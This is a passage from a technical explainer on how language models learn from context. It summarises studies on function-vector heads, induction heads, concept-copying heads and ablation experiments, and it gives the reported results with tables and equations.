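and the function vector is $v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of highest-ranked heads.

In a made-up example, a shuffled prompt ends with "Italy" and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.20. If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.26, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of about 0.053, so no head restores the task on its own.

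After shuffling, every answer is still a capital, so the prompt still indicates what kind of word should come next. Heads that help the model match the capital to the country therefore tend to rank above heads that convey only the type of answer.

### How well the vector works

On six tasks without examples, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer raised it to only 9.5%. With shuffled examples, the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, where Todd and colleagues used 100 heads, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They included only questions that the model answered correctly after ten ordinary examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. Including the other questions made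 little difference.

Naming capitals was the most successful of the six tasks in GPT-J, at 83.2%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences that look nothing like a list of examples:

| Beginning of the sentence | Capital appears without the vector | Capital appears with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| "A couple of years ago I visited [country], and" | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| "If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit" | 23.2% | 70.4% |
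| "When you think of [country]," | 7.4% | 72.4% |

When the second sentence was about Italy, GPT-J normally recommended Florence, but with the vector it recommended Rome.

The vector had little effect on some other tasks, including classifying sentiment, giving synonyms and naming an athlete's sport. A few heads can carry many tasks in a form the model can use elsewhere, but this method doesn't recover everything a model learns from examples.

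### What the vector contains

The same vector produces Rome for Italy and Bangkok for Thailand, so it can't contain the answer. It might make all capitals more probable and leave the model to pick the one most closely associated with the country. Decoding the vector with the unembedding matrix seems to support this, as the top five tokens are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built other vectors that decode to almost the same probabilities as the original function vector. On capitals, vectors that matched the original on the top 100 tokens gave 58.1% accuracy, and those that matched it on the whole vocabulary gave 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original. On antonyms, matching the top 100 tokens gave 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Promoting the right kind of word can help, but the function vector contains other information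 that the model needs.

Adding the vector in the early or middle layers worked best, and adding it near the end did almost nothing. Components in the middle layers probably respond to the vector and retrieve the right capital, since a vector that directly raised the logits of capitals should work in late layers too.

Antonyms provide a mathematical argument against another simple explanation. In some word embeddings, adding a fixed vector to one word gives a related word. Suppose a vector $v$ turned each word into its opposite in this way. If $w$ and $w'$ are the embeddings of "big" and "small", then

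$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and the two words have the same embedding. A fixed shift cannot produce antonyms in both directions, but a function vector can, because later layers process it nonlinearly.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues gave models a list of countries and tried to produce the capital of the last one by combining three other vectors:

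$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

In GPT-J, this combined vector was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for an ordinary prompt with ten examples. But in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the combined vector scored 37% and the direct one 73%. The combined vector also scored only 6% in GPT-J when the task was to translate the last word into French. The model may represent selecting a word and transforming it as separate operations in some tasks, but the results are too uneven to assume this in general.

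### How different the two kinds of head are

On a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads look a lot like induction heads. At the last position, the ten function-vector heads in GPT-J attended mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do the same, because the cue that ends the prompt also comes before each of those answers. But on repeated random tokens, only three of the ten had fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31).

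Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score is the head's average prefix-matching score over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. The function-vector score is the average effect from steps 4 and 5 above, over a range of few-shot tasks.

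They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers.

Still, the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors. This makes it hard to interpret an experiment that ablates heads ranked by just one score.

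### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over task prompts. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, particularly in larger models. But ablating induction heads also reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did, and the results for induction and function-vector heads became more similar as more heads were ablated. This seems to suggest that both kinds contribute to few-shot learning.

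That conclusion may be wrong. In a model with 1,024 heads, for example, the 20 strongest function-vector heads might rank between 50th and 100th for induction. Ablating the top 10% by induction score would then remove 102 heads, including all 20 of these. The model may lose accuracy because it has lost its function-vector heads, even though the researcher intended to test induction.

To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation "with exclusion". When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one on the list instead, so the number of ablated heads stayed the same. When they ablated function-vector heads, they did the same with heads in the top 2% for induction.

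With this change, ablating induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. Most of the earlier effect of ablating induction heads had therefore come from heads that also scored highly for function vectors. The difference between the effects of ablating the two kinds of head grew with model size, and the effects were similar in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

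The comparison favours function-vector heads in one way, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks keeps the researchers from choosing heads that matter only for the test tasks, but they may still be choosing heads that matter for few-shot tasks in general. This bias is less of a problem for the negative result about induction heads. If those heads drove few-shot learning through induction, they should matter more than random heads even when the function-vector heads remain.

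Both experiments leave intact the heads that score highly on both measures, so the results also don't show whether the model needs these heads for induction, for carrying a function vector, or for both.

Token-loss difference showed the reverse pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered it more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

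### A large effect from ablating few heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached a very different conclusion. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3%. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

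Many of their tasks used invented labels. In one, the model had to answer "Foo" if four letters repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Without examples, accuracy was about 50%, as good as guessing. With ten examples, the results were:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
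|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, pairs of words | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, pairs of words | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The largest fall from ablating 1% of heads was the 31.6 percentage points in the first row. Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% for deciding whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for ablating random heads. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ablating the top 1% reduced the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

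### Whether overlap explains the disagreement

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies might have overestimated the importance of induction heads. Some studies measured token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, some used only small models, and some may have ablated function-vector heads along with induction heads. The first two reasons don't apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The third might, because they chose which heads to ablate by prefix-matching score alone.

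This is plausible. Before introducing exclusion, Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random ones. The two studies therefore partly agree on the effect of ablation but disagree on which property of the heads explains it.

But overlap could explain the 31.6-point fall only if very few heads caused most of it. The top groups in Yin and Steinhardt's models shared at most 15% of their heads. If Llama-3-8B is similar, perhaps one or two of the ten ablated heads were strong function-vector heads, and possibly none were. One or two heads could have caused most of the fall, but this is untested because Crosbie and Shutova did not calculate function-vector scores and Yin and Steinhardt did not test the same models.

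Another experiment by Crosbie and Shutova is consistent with either induction heads or function-vector heads carrying the task. They left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3%, not much better than after ablating the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention usually did more harm than ablation. The heads clearly depend on attending where an induction head would. But function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples. At the final colon of the prompt, those answers are the tokens that followed earlier colons, so the same block would disable function-vector heads too.

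The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A model can answer "Foo" or "Bar" only by finding the right label in the prompt, which is close to what induction heads do. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a more varied set of tasks, including translation and naming the country of a park, where the model must supply the answer from its own knowledge. Induction heads could matter a lot for tasks with labels like "Foo" and "Bar" but little for that average. The HAPAX results are consistent with this, since discouraging copying hurt classification with the usual examples but not translation.

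Overlap may therefore explain the large drops, but this is not established. A direct test would repeat Crosbie and Shutova's tasks in the same two models while keeping the strongest function-vector heads intact. Overlap would explain the drops if they disappeared, but if they remained, induction heads would matter more for these tasks than Yin and Steinhardt's averages suggest.

### Heads that change during training

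A head's role can also change as the model trains. Yin and Steinhardt examined each Pythia model at eight points in training. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads, but these scores gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

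Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall. Induction may be easier to learn, so a head learns it first and later replaces it with something more useful for few-shot tasks. Alternatively, the head may keep doing induction alongside other things, and its score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second fits poorly with the ablations, in which function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first but call both conjectures.

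Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector scores rose. Induction may therefore help with few-shot tasks early in training, even if larger models later rely on it much less. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads need them in order to form. HAPAX did something similar, and function-vector heads still formed in a model with few strong induction heads. Function-vector heads may often start as induction heads, but this doesn't seem to be the only way they form.

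### Models that reuse their layers

The way developers build a model can also affect how much it relies on each kind of head. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters to two models that reuse layers. The "grown" model started with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers duplicated four layers from the middle, until it had 36. The copies started with the same weights as the originals but trained separately. The "looped" model had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice for each prompt. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

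Kapl and colleagues then repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they ablated larger shares of heads, removing induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. But in all three models, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, so Yin and Steinhardt's main result also held in these models.

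Duplication helped spread induction heads through the grown model. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model that already had high prefix-matching scores before the first duplication. Function-vector heads also spread through duplication but developed later, and six of the final twelve descended from two original heads.

The same experiments help explain why function-vector heads have so little influence on token-loss difference. When Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of heads, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions after the first few tokens, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. An ablation that adds 0.2 to both makes the model worse at predicting text but leaves the difference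 unchanged. An ablation that adds 0.2 only at the 500th token reduces the difference to 0.3. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads, even at late positions, but in the other two models, removing induction heads eventually raised it more.

The grown and looped models also gained more from a longer context. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model when both were given eight worked examples. The looped model outscored the ordinary one when given fewer examples, but its lead nearly disappeared with eight.

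To test whether reusing layers encourages a model to learn from context instead of memorising, Kapl and colleagues trained small models to label handwritten characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find them in the examples. The grown and looped models remained better than an ordinary 12-layer model at using examples of new characters, but they remembered the fixed labels less well. But an ordinary four-layer model scored about the same as the grown model on both tests, so the grown model's advantage in this experiment may come from starting out shallow rather than from duplicating layers.

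The evidence from the larger models is also limited. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of the differences in how much the models rely on induction heads could be due to chance.

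## Copying words by meaning rather than token by token

Function-vector heads can cause a model to translate, but they don't supply the word to translate. Other heads have to bring that word to the last position, and a basic induction head often can't, because it copies one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) give the example of a French phrase for "potatoes" that a tokenizer splits into "p", "ommes", "des" and "terre". The English word has two tokens, "pot" and "atoes". None of the French tokens corresponds to "pot", so translating token by token would fail.

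Feucht and colleagues propose that models have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the two-layer circuit. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, however many tokens it has. The researchers looked for both kinds in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

### Finding heads that carry a whole word

If a head carries a whole word, its output should help the model predict more than the next token. Take "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test works as follows:

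1. Write a clean prompt with some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens and "w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but give one head the output it had in the clean run at the last random token, just before the final "w".
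4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

A head that copied only the next token would carry "w" at the patched position. That wouldn't help the model predict "ax", since the prompt already contains "w". If the patch raises the probability of "ax", the head probably carried information about the rest of the word, which later heads moved forward by one position.

The concept-copying score is the average effect over a set $C$ of names and other terms with several tokens. If $c_2$ is the second token of the term $c$, $\tilde{p}_c$ is the corrupted prompt and $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, the score is

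$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(\Pr(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}_c;\ a_h \text{ from the clean run}) - \Pr(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}_c)\Big)$$

The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the term and measures the probability of the first one, directly after the patched position.

Single heads have small effects on this test. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7B was 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next highest was about ten times lower. Some heads also promoted the second token of a random sequence, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest for real terms, so the top concept heads don't seem to copy just any run of tokens.

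Few heads ranked highly on both scores. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, much as many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. This pattern was less clear in Pythia.

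The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". The last token is the first position where the model has processed the whole word, so the residual stream there can represent the word's meaning. Some heads attend to both places, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that these may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word.

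### What each kind of head is needed for

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by the same list in another form with the last entry missing. The second list might translate the words from French, give their opposites, put them in capitals or simply repeat them. Another version repeated meaningless combinations of tokens. The researchers mean-ablated the top heads on each score and checked whether the model still produced the first token of the right answer. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

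| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Accuracy collapses | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Large fall |

The opposite effects on nonsense and translation are stronger evidence than either result alone, because if one set of heads were simply more important to the model, ablating it should have done more damage to both tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because it can copy them by meaning or token by token.

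Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave broadly similar results, although ablating concept heads also impaired nonsense copying in OLMo. In Pythia, ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

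When the researchers used only single-token words in Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, so word length doesn't fully explain the difference. The gap was smaller, though, perhaps because token heads can help with translation when each word is a single token.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also ablated the top 32 token heads (about 3% of all heads in Llama-2-7B) and had the models copy whole passages. The models often paraphrased instead of failing outright. In one literary sentence, Llama-2-7B changed "in many cases" to "many times", left out "not without pleasure" and moved "from his fiery orb" earlier. Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

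The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", which suggests he could still access the word's meaning but not its spelling.

The paraphrases varied in quality. Only Llama-3-8B produced code equivalent to the original. Pythia turned the literary sentence into a statement of agreement with the comments it mentions when 32 heads were ablated, but stayed much closer to the original with 16 ablated and the first few words supplied. Lists of unrelated words were harder still. Llama-2-7B wrote new sentences with some of the words, while OLMo and Pythia copied none of them. These individual examples show that a model can keep the meaning of a passage after losing its exact wording, but not how often it does.

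### Separating the word from the task

As in earlier studies of induction heads, the ablations may disrupt more than copying. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score. Ablating concept heads could therefore hurt translation by removing information about the task rather than the word being translated. Feucht and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads from these ablations, and ablating function-vector heads also damaged translation.

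Patching distinguishes the two explanations better. The researchers ran Llama-2-7B on a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then copied the outputs of its concept heads into the model's run on a second prompt, which translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model often answered with the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the word but not the language, even though the patched heads included the strongest function-vector head. Patching about 80 heads worked best.

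Patching function-vector heads can change the output language without changing the word being translated. Moving these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. But the same kind of patch from Spanish-to-Italian to Japanese-to-Chinese did not make the model answer in Italian, so this effect depends on the languages.

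The concept heads' weights can also be used to read a word's meaning directly. Feucht and colleagues combined the value and output matrices of the top concept heads into a single matrix, applied it to the vector at the end of "cardinals", and decoded the result with the logit lens. Depending on the prompt, the decoded words related to sports, Catholicism or birds.

### Explaining an attention score

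These experiments show what the heads copy, but not why a head attends to one word instead of another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by dividing attention scores among pairs of features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by the text where it is active, for example "name of an aunt or uncle".

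Suppose that the vector at the current position contains features $u_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the vector at an earlier position contains features $v_n$ with strengths $b_n$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention score before the softmax is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n + \text{remainder}$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the autoencoder did not capture.

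Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown only that the model copied "Sally" from its first occurrence. The new method shows two influences on the attention to that word: the heads tend to attend to any name, and more strongly to the name of an aunt or uncle.

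To test this, the researchers took the 3–10% of heads that contributed most to the copying and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating those heads' attention. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. When they also held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

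The first step of the circuit also depended on more than position. Earlier heads recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". They attended to "Aunt" mainly because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position contributes, although position would matter in a text with several titles.

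On a longer prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model combined two kinds of match. At the second "Mary", the feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", as in literal induction. Features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. Both matches raised the score for "Sue", and the model answered "Sue".

The method is limited because attention depends on how a position's score compares with all the others. Explaining a high score for "Sally" therefore doesn't fully explain why the head ignored another word. The method can also leave a large part of a score unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides up the scores differently, and it also shows how much of each score the identified features don't explain.

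### Approximate matches and the 2022 conjecture

Olsson and colleagues (2022) conjectured that induction heads in large models match similar tokens and predict similar continuations. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for approximate matching in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of the heads they studied responds to rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main contribution to the attention score comes from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promotes another line break, so it copies the token exactly even though it matches the context only approximately.

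The vocabulary lists could involve the reverse, because each word follows a number. A head at the second "10." could find the right word by matching the number exactly, but the model then has to produce a different word with the same meaning. So the two studies support different halves of the conjecture, and neither shows that heads of this kind account for most in-context learning.

Some heads also change a meaning as they copy it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence with the opposite of "petit" (small), a limited group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features that these heads use at the current position, the model began to predict "petit" or its synonyms instead of "grand".

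Luger and colleagues found other heads that matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, while those in middle layers tended to match more loosely. A prefix-matching score counts only exact repetitions, so it can miss these looser heads. Experiments that choose heads by this score, including Yin and Steinhardt's, can therefore give stronger evidence against a large role for literal induction in a task than against a large role for approximate induction.

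Names such as "concept head" can also suggest too narrow a function. Luger and colleagues examined a head already known to help track the width of a line of text, and found that it also connected fragments of long words and the two halves of years such as 1776. A head that stands out on one task may do something quite different in most ordinary text.

### When a word has several possible continuations

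Exact matching is not enough when the same word has been followed by different words earlier in the text. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with random tokens in repeating blocks. Suppose the blocks are A B C, B C A and C B A, in random order. C is followed by A in B C A and by B in C B A, so a basic induction head would split its attention between them. The main experiment used four different orderings of eight tokens and repeated each ordering eight times. The researchers also made harder sequences in which the blocks themselves formed larger repeating groups.

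Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers increasingly attended to continuations from the right kind of block, while others in earlier layers kept attending to all continuations. When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

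To find out how the later heads distinguish between blocks, Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of each head. For some heads, which they call context-matching heads, the probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the current block was the same as the one before it. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was a previous-token head. When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost lost its ability to select those from the right block.

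A chain of previous-token heads can explain this. The vector at the previous position may already contain information about the token before it, so copying that vector brings in information from two tokens back, and repeated copying can reach further. An induction head can then match several tokens instead of one. The heads may therefore detect nothing more abstract than repeats of longer stretches of text. The probe results don't settle this, because a match between the current block and the last one could produce the same results.

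Matching earlier tokens isn't always enough to predict the next word. One test prompt mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says that seeing the Alamo made the writer realise "how much I liked San". The words just before the last "San" don't match those before either city, so matching a longer stretch of text wouldn't help. A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average across 32 prompts. The test measured only attention, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on the late head or how the information about the Alamo reached that head.

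### Copying a list in order

Exact copying preserves word order, but a paraphrase may change it. People who recall a word from a list tend to recall its neighbours next, most often the following word but sometimes the preceding one. Bajaj and colleagues studied the effect of order in models using the lists of 500 random words described earlier, averaging the predictions over 5,000 orderings so that associations between particular words would largely cancel out. In most of the models, the word directly after the repeated one was clearly more likely than the rest, while the repeated word's other neighbours were no more likely than distant words. In Llama, the following word was only slightly more likely. The base version of Mistral was most likely to repeat the same word, but the instruction-tuned version was most likely to predict the next one.

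Ablating high-scoring induction heads weakened a strong preference for the next word, but ablating other heads often increased it. This suggests that some of those other heads normally work against copying in order.

In a further test, the prompt showed how to copy lists of 14 letters and ended with a new list to copy. The table gives the probability that, after one letter, the model produced the letter that came next in the original list:

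| Model | Intact | Top 50 induction heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The letters were in random order, so their meanings could not help the model reproduce the list. The large effects therefore fit the finding that nonsense copying depends on token heads. The comparison was less consistent when other numbers of heads were ablated. Ablating 25 random heads in the base version of Llama did slightly more damage than ablating the top 25 induction heads, and ablating 100 random heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen reduced the probability to zero. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

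## The same task given by instruction and by example

A user can get a model to name the capital of Egypt by listing other countries with their capitals, or by writing "Map a country to its capital city". On a set of 50 simple tasks, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was right about 85% of the time, whether it was given ten examples or a written instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used function vectors to find out whether the same heads carry the task in both cases.

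### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

The original method tests whether a head's average output on correct examples helps the model when the examples are shuffled. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They tried three replacements for the instruction, each with about the same length and probability under the model:

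| Replacement | How the researchers chose it | Example, in place of "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tokens | Each token is about as probable, given those before it, as its counterpart in the instruction | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| Ordinary text | A fragment of a Wikipedia article | "The adult cattle egret" |
| Another instruction | Written for a different task | "Change to past state" |

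They showed a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, examples of each task and had it write about 200 short instructions and a similar number of longer ones. They kept the five that worked best for each task. The rest of the procedure followed the original. They averaged each head's effect over tasks, instruction lengths and the three replacements, and built the vectors from the top 20 heads.

The main experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Eight other models from the Llama and OLMo-2 families served as further checks. The tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection and included giving antonyms, translating words, forming the past tense and picking the animal from a list of objects. Davidson and colleagues left out some classification tasks, such as sentiment, because a short instruction often doesn't specify which labels to use, as examples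 do.

### How well instruction vectors work

Without any intervention, the four main models had the following average accuracy:

| Model | Question alone | Shuffled examples | Written instruction | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15% | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 19% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13% | 20% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 18% | 85% | 85% |

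In the best models, adding an instruction vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when the prompt contained only the question. That is a large gain from one vector, but still well below what the written instruction achieves. The vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. They worked particularly badly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because the researchers added them at layer 11, while layer 15 worked best for that model.

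Instruction vectors also performed poorly when the prompt contained shuffled examples. Vectors extracted from examples did worse on a question alone than on shuffled examples, but the mismatch reduced their performance less.

Adding both kinds of vector gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this gain comes from intervening more strongly, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. Doubling a vector matched the combination less often when the researchers tested vectors from one type of prompt on the other type, which suggests that combining them also adds some information that one vector alone lacks.

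### How many heads the two sets share

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. So most of the heads that best convey a task from examples differ from those that best convey it from an instruction, even in a model that performs equally well with either.

Yet four is far more than chance would produce. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share on average

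$$\frac{20 \times 20}{1024} \approx 0.4$$

heads. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, the figure is 0.6. The observed overlap is more than ten times as high in both cases. Random sets are an easy standard to beat, since heads that carry tasks tend to be in similar layers, but the result is hard to reconcile with two unrelated mechanisms.

The cutoff of 20 heads also affects the comparison. The top heads for examples had average effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as the top heads for instructions, but the difference was much smaller for typical heads in the top 100. Instructions seem to act through many heads with small effects, so a list of 20 would leave out more of the instruction mechanism than of the example mechanism. Some of the omitted heads may be shared by both mechanisms.

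### Separating the heads from their outputs

A function vector depends on which heads the researcher selects and on the prompts that supply their average outputs. Davidson and colleagues varied the two independently. If $\mathcal{A}^X$ is the set of heads selected with prompts of type $X$, and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t,Y}$ is the average output of head $h$ for task $t$ on prompts of type $Y$, the vector is

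$$v_t^{X,Y} = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}^X} \bar{a}_h^{\,t,Y}$$

An ordinary function vector uses the same type of prompt, either instructions or examples, to select the heads and to record their outputs. The two mixed versions, which select heads with one type and record outputs with the other, both did worse. The choice of heads therefore matters even when the outputs come from the same prompts, and the same heads produce less useful outputs under the other type of prompt.

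As a control, the researchers built vectors from the heads with the least effect under either type of prompt. These left accuracy at the baseline, while vectors from the heads with the most negative effects often lowered it. An arbitrary set of heads would therefore not have produced the partial success of the mixed vectors.

The mixed vectors usually worked better with instruction heads and example outputs than with example heads and instruction outputs. Davidson and colleagues conclude that following instructions makes use of heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They support this with the average effect of each set of heads on the probability of the right answer. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the effects in percentage points were:

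| Heads | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |
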